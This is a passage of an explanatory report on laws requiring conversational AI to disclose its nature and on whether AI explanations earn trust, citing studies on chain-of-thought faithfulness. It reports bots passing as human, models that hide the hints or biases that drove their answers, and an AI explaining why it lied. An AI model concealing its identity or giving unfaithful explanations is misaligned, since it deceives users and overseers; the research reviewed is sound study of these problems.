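Suppose a company's bot makes 10,000 calls a year and earns €10 on each while it passes for human, or €100,000 in total. If people find out, the company loses €50,000 in departing customers, refunds and staff time. These amounts are invented. The company's gain from hiding the bot depends on how much it would lose by disclosing it. For that loss, the example uses three rounded figures from the field experiments and treats each as a loss of income.

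| Income lost through disclosure | Yearly gain from hiding | Hiding stops paying when the chance of exposure reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as for the human-sounding freight bot | €5,000 | 10% |
| 11%, as for the plain freight bot | €11,000 | 22% |
| 80%, as for the loan bot | €80,000 | never |

The 22 percent limit applies to the whole year, and every call is another opportunity for somebody to find out. If each call independently has a probability *s* of leading to public exposure, the chance that at least one of *n* calls does so is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. With 10,000 calls, this reaches 22 percent when *s* is about 1 in 40,000. In the first row of the table, the limit on *s* is about 1 in 95,000. One listener who sends a recording to a newspaper is enough to expose the practice, and so is one unhappy employee. A deployer that makes many calls and would lose little by disclosing has little reason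 to take that risk.

In the bottom row, the unsolicited sales call, hiding pays even if exposure is certain, because the company would lose €80,000 by being honest and only €50,000 by being caught. A lender that looked only at these sums would keep the secret unless something else, such as a fine, raised the cost of being caught above €80,000. The practical case against hiding is therefore weakest for these calls, even though the moral case is strongest there because the customer has most to lose and four out of five of the sales depend on her not knowing that she is talking to a machine.

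## What does the law require a conversational AI to disclose?

If a lender earns more by hiding its bot than it would lose by being found out, it won't disclose the bot unless the law makes hiding it more expensive. Disclosure laws differ in which AI systems they cover. California's law applies to bots that deceive people in order to sell something or win votes. The European Union's applies to almost any AI system that talks with the public, and laws in a dozen American states apply to companion chatbots. Other rules give people a right to an explanation when an AI system helps to decide something important about them, such as whether they get a loan.

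### California's bot law

California's bot law took effect on July 1, 2019, according to the law firm Steptoe's *No Bots About It*. The text, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, makes it unlawful to use a bot when four conditions hold together:

1. The bot communicates online with a person in California.
2. Whoever uses the bot intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity.
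3. The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
4. The deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The law forbids one kind of deception, and people who use a bot avoid liability if they disclose that it is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people. The law therefore doesn't require every bot to identify itself.

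The third condition, deception about the content of the communication, may be the hardest to prove. Suppose a Californian lender put a sales bot on its website under a human name. The lender would plainly intend to mislead customers about whether they were talking to a machine, but if every statement about the loan was true, it could argue that it had not deceived them about the content. A prosecutor might answer that "I'm Laura, and I've arranged hundreds of these" is also content. The fourth condition excludes many other cases, such as the AI accounts on Reddit that posed as a rape survivor and other people. Those accounts deceived people about content, but they sold nothing and sought no votes.

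The law also defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, a definition that excludes ordinary telephone calls. A bill to revise the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

### Europe's duty to inform

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system. The duty applies regardless of anyone's intentions or whether the system is selling something. The notice must be clear and distinguishable and come no later than the first interaction. The amendments of July 2026, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed many of the Act's other duties but not this one, even for systems already on the market.

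The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the details. They came out in English on July 20 and in the other EU languages by November 5. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators will probably start from them. For phone calls, the Commission expects a spoken statement at the beginning, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A special tone is not enough by itself, and neither is the word "assistant" or a sentence in the terms and conditions. The freight bot that called itself first "intelligent customer service" and then the dispatcher would probably fail this standard.

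The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this. The Commission thus combines the announcement Walsh proposed in 2015 with the honest answer Gausen and colleagues want.

The Commission goes further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. It says they must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The second requirement only partly discloses an agent's purpose, because it covers whom the agent is working for but not what it is trying to get. Article 50(1) itself mentions only that people are dealing with an AI system, so a court could decide that the Commission has read too much into it.

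A provider may leave out the notice if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission would allow this only where there is "almost no doubt left". The provider must consider what an average member of the audience would realise, and the audience includes everyone likely to encounter the system, even people it isn't aimed at. A human-sounding voice counts against leaving out the notice, and a provider cannot rely on the exception if the audience includes children, old people or others who may find the system harder to recognise. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A public help-desk chatbot needs the notice, as would the pizza bot in De Cicco and colleagues' experiment.

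The disclosure rule has two further exemptions. The police may use an undercover AI agent if the law authorises it for investigating crime, but an AI hotline that takes crime reports from the public must disclose that it is a machine. Researchers need not disclose that a system built solely for science is a machine, for instance when testing whether people can tell a synthetic voice from a real one, though the ordinary rules of research ethics still apply.

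### Who is responsible, and what a breach costs

California's law applies to whoever uses the bot, while Article 50(1) applies to the *provider*, the organisation that develops or commissions a system and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Google would be the provider of its system for making bookings by phone, and a customer who used it to book her own dinner at a restaurant would have no duty under the article. A lender that builds its own sales bot is also a provider.

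The law is less clear when a lender buys a bot and switches off the notice telling users that they are talking to a machine. The Commission holds that a company which modifies a bought system and runs it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, but it is unclear whether changing one setting counts as modifying it. The lender may still be liable under EU consumer law, which forbids misleading omissions.

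The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. The invented company from the last section would lose €80,000 a year if its loan bot disclosed what it was and €50,000 if someone exposed it. If the company's turnover is €2 million, the largest possible fine is €60,000, which raises the cost of exposure to €110,000. Hiding the bot then still pays unless the chance of exposure reaches 73 percent (80,000 ÷ 110,000). A company with a turnover of €1 billion, running the same bot, risks a fine of €30 million, so hiding it stops paying at a chance of about 0.3 percent. The threat of a fine is therefore a much stronger deterrent for a large company than for a small one, although both results assume the maximum fine, and regulators are supposed to adjust fines to the seriousness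 of the case.

Anyone with reason to suspect a breach may complain to the authorities. The EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as Google does with Gemini, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported in the summer that several member states had not yet appointed their national authorities.

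### Companions and automated calls in the United States

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which some people talk with every evening for months. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares these laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

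All twelve require clear and conspicuous disclosure that the user is communicating with an AI system. Some require this only at the start, others repeatedly or continuously during long conversations, and several are stricter for minors. New York's law requires a reminder at least every three hours during a conversation, and California's 2025 law set the same interval for users the operator knows are minors. Washington will forbid companion chatbots to tell any user that they are human, while several other states forbid this only with minors. California has since added more duties for companion chatbots that children can use, including age checks and settings that only a parent can change, according to *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie.

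These laws will seldom apply to a caller like Duplex. Most cover only chatbots that behave like people and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Five states more broadly cover any bot that simulates human conversation, but every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots that serve business purposes.

Federal law on automated calls comes closer. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A company therefore generally needs consent before using such a voice to call someone's mobile, or to make a sales call to someone's home. The call must also begin by identifying the business or person responsible for it. The ruling did not require callers to disclose that the voice was artificial, but the agency proposed such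 a requirement later that year. So a lender in the United States could not lawfully repeat the Chinese loan experiment on customers' mobile phones without first getting their consent, but the consent rules give little protection to a restaurant with an ordinary business landline.

### Explaining a decision

A loan applicant may know that she is dealing with a machine but not why it turned her down. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. She must request them from the deployer, here the lender, rather than from the company that built the system.

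According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), this right arises only when a deployer makes a decision based on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex III also lists critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes it. The decision must also have legal effects, or affect the person about as seriously, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

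It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules on Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, but do not name Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates. On that reading, the right has existed since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that in practice the right will apply from December 2027.

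The second reading seems more likely to prevail because of a provision in the official amending text on EUR-Lex. For high-risk systems already in use before the new date, the provision applies the Act to operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, and their operators have until August 2030 to comply. A private lender that keeps an old scoring system unchanged might therefore not have to give explanations under Article 86 even in 2028.

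Until then, the applicant can turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about her. Article 22 limits decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision, she can ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. A recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law, also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision.

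Many scholars have doubted that the GDPR's right to an explanation achieves much. As *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, the GDPR's provision on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender may try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. Article 86 of the AI Act has no such limit. The Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR right in February 2025, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough.

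Both laws concern decisions about a person. Neither gives her a right to be told, while she is talking to a machine, what it is meant to get her to do. The EU's rules on political advertising come closer, because they require advertisements to name their sponsor.

### One call, two laws

Suppose a booking system like Duplex uses a convincing human voice to phone a restaurant in San Francisco, and then one in Paris, on behalf of Ms Ortiz. Here is how the two laws would probably treat the five opening lines from the beginning of this report.

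| Opening | California's bot law | Article 50(1) and the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a table, no mention of AI | Lawful | Breach |
| "Hi, it's, um, Laura" | Lawful | Breach |
| "I am an AI system" | Lawful | Meets the article, but the guidelines also want Ms Ortiz's name |
| "I am an AI system", names Ms Ortiz and gives both times she would accept | Lawful | Meets both, and volunteers the times |
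| "I am an AI system", and the reason for phoning | Lawful | Meets the article, and volunteers the reason but not the name |

California's column has the same entry in every row because the call is not online and its content is true. Ms Ortiz does want a table, and even the name "Laura" misleads the restaurant only about who is asking. Had California's law been in force in 2018, it would hardly have affected Google's demonstration that year. The federal rule on artificial voices requires the call to name whoever is responsible for it, so the San Francisco restaurant may be told that the call is from Google without being told that the caller is an AI.

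In Paris, the receptionist must be told that the caller is a machine. The Commission expressly includes people who answer on behalf of a business, so the rule covers her even though the booking is with the restaurant. Google's usual opening in 2026 would satisfy the article. The experimental version on its Pixel phones, which also names the user, would satisfy the guidelines as well.

Neither law requires the caller to disclose that Ms Ortiz could come at half past seven, or that the system is holding a table for her elsewhere, although the restaurant would probably care more about these facts than about her name. Article 86 doesn't help the restaurant either, because choosing where to have dinner is not on the list of high-risk uses.

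### Too many notices, or too few

People may stop noticing "This is an AI-powered assistant" once every call begins with it, just as they click away cookie banners without reading them. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and says that one prominent notice is usually enough, and that providers should keep reminders for riskier settings, such as conversations with children, companion chatbots, or advice about money and insurance. An AI notice is easier to take in without much attention than a cookie banner, because it contains a single fact, whereas with a cookie banner people have to choose between options they don't understand.

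The objection is stronger against the repeated reminders that the companion laws require. Someone who has talked with a chatbot every night for months knows that it is a machine, so a reminder after three hours doesn't correct a mistake. It might usefully interrupt a conversation that has gone on too long, but a suggestion to go to bed might work as well. Reminders make more sense for children and for users who are starting to believe that the chatbot is a person.

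The European rule's exception for obvious AI is so narrow that a shop must label even a chatbot that nobody would mistake for an employee. Businesses can object that this goes too far, because a clumsy label can reduce customers' trust. But the Act lets providers give the notice before the chat begins, which did no harm in the pizza experiment. A broader exception would also let each provider decide whether its own chatbot could pass for a human.

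The Commission's demand that agents name their principals is harder to defend as a rule for every case. A diner gives her name for a booking anyway, but a collector who sends an agent to ask the price of a painting may have good reason to stay anonymous. A human calling for the collector could normally refuse to name him. In such a case, it would be enough for the agent to say that it acts for a private buyer, but the guidelines do not offer that option.

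In the United States, critics more often complain that the rules exempt too much. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get states to exempt some of their key products from chatbot safety rules. There are good reasons for narrow laws, however. American courts are wary of laws that compel people to speak, so a law that punishes deception in sales and elections is more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that makes every automated account identify itself. The laws on companion chatbots mainly address dependence, self-harm and the protection of children, concerns that have little to do with a system that books restaurants.

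Each exemption leaves out people such as the receptionist who answers a booking machine's call. In most of the country, no state law requires the machine to identify itself to her, so she depends on the policy of the company that makes it. Lawmakers may yet change this, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Companies object that so many different laws would be expensive to follow. For telephone calls, at least, they could comply with most of them cheaply by having the machine say "I am an AI system" at the start of every call, regardless of the state.

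## Does explaining its decisions make an identified AI more trusted, and rightly so?

People who know that a system is an AI still can't tell whether to accept its decisions. Its deployer can also have it give reasons for them. Explainable AI (XAI), the research field that builds and tests such explanations, has largely assumed that people who understand a system will trust it more. They may well, but more trust helps them only if the system deserves it. A good explanation should also lower their trust when the system is wrong.

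### One refusal, explained five ways

Suppose that Mr Novak asks an online shop to take back a coffee machine 40 days after delivery. The shop's terms promise a refund for 14 days and leave later requests to its service bot, which has introduced itself as an AI. The bot calculates a score and pays if the score is at least 50:

score = 100 − (days since delivery) − 10 × (refunds in the past year) + 5 × (years as a customer)

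Mr Novak has had three refunds in the past year and has been a customer for two years, so he scores 100 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 40, and the bot refuses. The shop and its figures are invented. The bot could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

| Kind of explanation | What the bot could tell Mr Novak |
|---|---|
| Rule or cause | "Our terms promise a refund for 14 days, and you asked after 40." |
| Weight of each factor | "Compared with our average customer, you lost 20 points for earlier refunds, 15 for the delay and 10 for your short time with us." |
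| Smallest change | "If you had been a customer for four years instead of two, I would have paid." |
| Confidence | "I am 73 percent sure that our staff would refuse too." |
| Displayed reasoning | "He asked after 40 days, well past the 14 in our terms. He has also had several refunds lately. I should refuse." |

Early AI programs, which applied rules written by people, could explain a decision by giving the rule. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) discusses a program that recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit. People had to decide beforehand what counts as high inflation, so the explanation left that out. Mr Novak's rule is true but leaves out even more. The shop often pays after 14 days, and a customer of four years with one earlier refund would have scored 70 on the same day and got her money.

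The weights show more of the calculation, but they depend on a comparison, here with the average customer who asks for a refund. That customer asks after 25 days, has had one other refund and has been with the shop for four years, which gives 85 points. Mr Novak has 45 fewer, and the bot's sentence splits that difference among the factors. The split is exact because the score is a simple sum. For more complicated systems, XAI tools often fit a simple formula that imitates the system close to one case. That formula may be badly wrong for other cases, and such formulas can give widely varying estimates of how much a factor matters.

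An explanation by the smallest change is a *counterfactual explanation*. It states that the outcome came about because certain facts had certain values, and that other values would have produced a different outcome if everything else had stayed the same. Let *x* be the facts about the customer, *f*(*x*) the system's decision, *y*′ the outcome the customer wanted and *d* a measure of distance. The ideal counterfactual is the set of facts *x*′ that

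minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′.

Nobody needs to understand how *f* works to use the result, and a computer can search for it by trying different inputs. The difficulty lies in *d*. Mr Novak was 10 points short, so he would have got his money if he had asked 10 days sooner, had one refund fewer or been a customer for two years longer. Days, refunds and years have no common scale, a problem that *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) raises about the method in general. One remedy is to divide each change by the amount *s* by which customers typically differ in that respect, and add up the results:

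*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / *s*ₖ

If customers typically differ by 8 days, 1 refund and 4 years, the three changes have distances of 10/8 = 1.25, 1/1 = 1 and 2/4 = 0.5. The bot therefore tells Mr Novak about the two extra years, the closest change but the one he can do least about. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends giving people several different counterfactuals for this reason. The search must also be limited to possible customers, so the number of refunds has to be a whole number.

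The confidence figure does not explain the refusal, but it may be the most useful information for someone deciding whether to complain. If it is accurate, the shop's staff would overturn about 27 of every 100 refusals like this one.

A deployer can offer displayed reasoning only if a language model makes the decision. Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work towards an answer, and the deployer can show customers all of it, a summary or none of it.

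These explanations all concern decisions the system has already made. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) proposes also telling people what a system intends to do.

### What people want to know when they ask why

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things. He concluded that explanation is a social act in which someone passes on knowledge in a conversation and chooses what to include based on what she thinks the other person already believes.

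People tend to ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another that they expected. Miller calls the first the fact and the second the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

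Mr Novak may be asking why the bot refused him a refund but gave one to his neighbour, who also returned a coffee machine after 40 days. The 14-day rule doesn't explain the difference, because it applies equally to both of them. If the neighbour is the customer who scored 70, his extra refunds account for 20 of the 30 points between them, and her longer time with the shop accounts for the other 10. He needs to hear only about those two differences. This makes the bot's explanation simpler, but the bot has to find out whom he is comparing himself with.

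Miller also found that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes, not a complete list, and that causes satisfy them more than probabilities do. So Mr Novak will probably find "73 percent sure" a disappointing explanation, even if it would help him decide whether to complain.

Explanations given only on request will mostly reach people who were already suspicious, because people tend to ask when they are surprised. A customer who trusts a bot too much is not surprised when it makes a mistake, so she doesn't ask. If the shop owes her €90 and the bot offers €40, she may accept the €40. A shop that wants to protect customers like her has to volunteer an explanation whenever a customer stands to lose something.

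The customer may also want to understand the decision, while the shop wants him to accept it. Miller acknowledges that a less likely explanation may build trust better than the true cause because it is more convincing. He distinguishes an explanation from a *justification*, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. "You asked after 40 days" justifies the refusal quite well, even though Mr Novak's earlier refunds lost him more points than the delay did.

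### A convincing reason and the real one

An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to the person who hears it, and *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the output. An explanation can be either one without the other. For example, if a bot refused everyone who writes without capital letters and gave that as its reason, the explanation would be faithful but implausible.

Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, it writes the explanation in a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that this second computation uses what drove the first. The model may simply construct a likely story, as a new employee might if asked to explain a colleague's decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models tend to tell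 people what they want to hear, and that asking for an explanation may change the model's decision.

A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful because the model writes it before the answer, and the answer can depend on it. But it may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher changes one thing in the input, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions what she changed. In the paper's example, a model judges it generous that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The researcher then inserts the word "secretly". If the judgement changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. Anyone could test a refund bot the same way, by sending it a polite and a blunt version of the same request. If it refunds the polite customer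 but refuses the blunt one and cites only the 14 days, its explanation has left out the effect of tone.

The test cannot show why the model left something out. The second computation may have ignored the factor or used it without naming it, and *What Would Falsify It?* argues that only examining the model's internal workings can distinguish the two. The difference matters to someone trying to repair the model, but the blunt customer has learned nothing useful in either case.

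### How often models leave out what moved them

Researchers usually measure this by adding a hint to a question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one of six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, Young told the model that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, or that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times.

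The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, as judged by a language model. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and larger models did not do clearly better. These percentages depend heavily on the test. Another automatic method put the overall rate at 82.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8 percent of the time here but only 39 percent in an earlier study by Anthropic, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Omissions appear to be common even when researchers make the hint hard to miss.

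Models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer least often, in only 35.5 percent of cases. This should worry anyone who appeals a refusal to the same bot that issued it. If the bot can see its first decision, it may repeat that decision to stay consistent and give a new reason for it.

Customers usually see only the final answer, where omissions are more frequent. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched the chains of thought and the answers separately for words connected with the hint.

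| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The answers therefore left out the hint about two-thirds of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned it in 819 answers, although 93 percent of its chains of thought did. Part of this gap has innocent explanations. The models were told to choose an answer, not to explain it, so a reply of "B" does not imply that the model worked it out without help. The word search also misses paraphrases. An omission is harder to excuse when a refund bot gives a customer a reason, because the customer will assume that this reason decided the outcome.

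Service bots also use tools to look things up. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions where they could slant the answer towards the user's known preferences, such as liberal or conservative views. The models learned of the preference either from the user's message or from a tool that fetched the same text. When they slanted an answer, all 15 models were less likely to state this decision in their chain of thought if the information had come from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

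Telling the models to name their sources reduced the gap in unannounced slanting for seven of them and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap shrank mainly because the models became less open about the user's message. The researchers tested preferences, not refund histories, but their result suggests that the bot is more likely to tell Mr Novak about his three refunds if he mentions them himself than if it finds them in his file.

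*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on decisions about customers. They had seven models decide on loans, job interviews and university places, using pairs of applications that differed in a single respect. They looked for factors that shifted decisions but were cited by the models in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed, and found some in every model. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when they were written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often and mentioned religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one and said in the other that his creditworthiness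 outweighed them.

These effects are small, and because the researchers searched for unmentioned factors, their results don't show what share of all explanations is unfaithful. The variations were written by a language model, which may sometimes have changed more than it should. Still, no applicant could have discovered the influence of religion by reading the reasons, because each set of reasons was sensible by itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) likewise found signs that, on ordinary questions with no planted hint, models reach an answer first and justify it afterwards.

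A model's frank admission of bias does not show that it deserves more trust. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to explain their mistakes after they misjudged an author's age. The model that most often blamed stereotypes, in 68 of its 114 explanations, was also the most strongly influenced by them.

Some kinds of self-explanation are more dependable because a computer can check them. A model can name a small change that it believes would reverse its decision, and the deployer can make that change and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are consistently better at naming changes that do reverse their decisions. Like any counterfactual, though, one that passes this check shows that a factor played a part but doesn't rule out others. If a model correctly says that a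 different income would have reversed its decision about an applicant, the applicant's religion may also have played a part.

A shop can avoid much of the problem by letting the scoring formula, rather than the language model, make the decision. The model can then put the recorded points into a friendly sentence, and the shop would only have to check that the sentence matches the record.

### When reasons crowd out what people know

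Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how people respond to an AI's reasoning in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. The 752 participants played hiring managers and knew that an AI was advising them. They studied ten past cases, then predicted whether hiring each new candidate was the right decision. They made a first choice alone, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final choice, earning 7.5 cents for each correct answer.

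In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also had a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others, and were told that the AI did not have it. The researchers designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people without the third rating and less accurate than people with it. One group saw only the AI's recommendation, another also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and another saw three paragraphs.

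| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra rating | Accuracy gained with the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Showing the AI's reasoning raised agreement with it in both halves, and the length of the reasoning made little difference, although the increase for the brief version in the first half narrowly missed statistical significance. In the first half the added agreement was useful because the AI's judgments were better than the participants'. In the second half the participants had important information that the AI lacked, yet those who read its reasoning deferred to it about four percentage points more often than those who saw none.

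The last column overstates the harm a little. Chen and colleagues measured each group's gain from its own starting point. The reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, so they had less room to improve. The agreement figures for the second half are better evidence.

A more serious doubt is that participants read rewritten versions of the AI's reasoning, because the raw reasoning was too long. For the extensive version, the researchers had a language model rewrite it as three reasons supporting the decision, in the style of someone thinking aloud. For the brief version, they asked for a single line of reasoning with a clear conclusion and ruled out endings such as "difficult to decide". In Miller's terms, participants read a justification. In one brief example, the AI recommended rejecting a candidate because a better-educated past candidate with the same experience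 had not been hired. The explanation omitted another past candidate who was hired with that same higher level of education and even less experience.

Raw reasoning with its doubts left in might have made people more careful. But AI companies also show users shortened versions, so the experiment is a fair test of what many people see. The result may not hold for people with expertise, or for people who find out when they are wrong, since these participants never learned which of their answers were correct.

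Mr Novak is in a similar position to the hiring managers in the second half. Suppose he knows that one of his three refunds was for a kettle the shop sent him by mistake, while the bot's records show only the refund. That fact ought to make him object, but if the experiment is a guide, three fluent paragraphs about the shop's policy would make him a little less likely to rely on it.

### Explanations that helped

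Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, got a better result with a different kind of explanation. They showed 160 people photographs of 15 dishes and asked them to estimate the calories with help from an AI, which was right about 11 of the dishes. In each round, people said whether they thought the AI could do better than they could, then chose between its estimate and their own. The researchers called trust *appropriate* when a person correctly judged who would do better and chose that estimate.

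A basic explanation listed the data source, the calorie count and the answer. Three longer ones each began with a declaration of principle:

| Explanation | What it added | Appropriate trust |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | nothing | 41.8% |
| Honesty | how confident the AI was and what that figure meant | 43.3% |
| Transparency | how it had matched the photograph to a similar dish | 41.0% |
| Fairness | where its data might be biased | 55.2% |

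Only the explanation about bias made a clear difference. Length can't be the reason, since the three longer explanations averaged between 125 and 130 words. All three included a confidence figure, but the explanation about bias also gave a specific reason to doubt the answer. For a photograph of a curry, it said that the people who had labelled it were all from Western countries, none of them was a chef, and they had disagreed about one ingredient. Someone who cooks Indian food can use this to decide whether she knows better.

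The improvement is smaller than it looks, however, because it excludes cases where people chose the better estimate while believing the other was better, which the researchers classed as inconsistent. With these cases included, people chose the better estimate about 75 percent of the time with the basic explanation and about 77 percent after reading about bias. Reading about bias mostly brought people's beliefs into line with their choices. Over-trust rose from 5.0 to 8.8 percent, but the change was not statistically significant.

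After each round, people also reported how much they trusted the AI. This reported trust grew and recovered best with the honesty explanations, which had barely improved appropriate trust. A deployer who relied on a customer satisfaction survey would probably have chosen them over explanations that improved appropriate trust more.

Sometimes an explanation ought to reduce trust. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, asked 156 people about situations in which a human or AI teammate explained what it had done. Explanations increased trust in an AI that had disobeyed an order, but reduced trust in one that had lied. An AI may disobey for a good reason that the person who gave the order didn't know about, such as a danger that only the machine had detected. But an AI that explains why it lied confirms that it is willing to lie, so the listener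 is right to trust it less. The same may apply to a bot that has passed for a human called Laura and then explains that customers prefer it that way, though the researchers did not test that case.

The study measured how much people trusted the teammate, not whether the teammate deserved that trust. It shows that an explanation doesn't automatically raise trust. This is encouraging, because people were evidently responding to what the machine had done and not just to its having given a reason.

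### When an explanation should change someone's mind

An explanation can calibrate trust only if it is more convincing when the decision is right than when it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of a bot's refusals are correct, and that it can produce a convincing explanation for 90 percent of its refusals, whether correct or mistaken. When a customer hears a convincing explanation, the chance that the refusal is correct is still 80 percent. If he feels surer than before, the explanation has persuaded him without giving him any evidence.

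Now suppose that only 30 percent of the mistaken refusals come with a convincing explanation. Of every 100 refusals, 72 are correct and convincing (0.9 × 80) and 6 are mistaken and convincing (0.3 × 20). A customer who hears a convincing explanation can be 92 percent sure that the refusal is correct (72 ÷ 78). Of the 22 refusals with unconvincing explanations, only 8 are correct (36 percent), so a customer who hears one should complain.

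An explanation is nearly useless for deciding whether to trust a language model if the model can write an equally sensible one for either decision, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for the two loan applications. The same is true of any summary that gives only the reasons in favour. Such explanations raise trust by about the same amount whether or not it is warranted. In the first half of the hiring experiment, the extra trust happened to help because the AI was the better judge, but the reasoning contained no warning when that stopped being true.

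An explanation will be harder to believe when the decision is wrong only if it contains something the listener can compare with what she knows. The curry explanation contained such a detail, the weak point in the data. Feedback probably helped too, since Mehrotra and colleagues showed people the correct answer after every dish, so they could learn when the AI's uncertainty was justified. Customers seldom get such feedback, because a shop that wrongly refuses a refund doesn't usually discover the mistake and tell them. They therefore depend even more on being able to check the reasons themselves.

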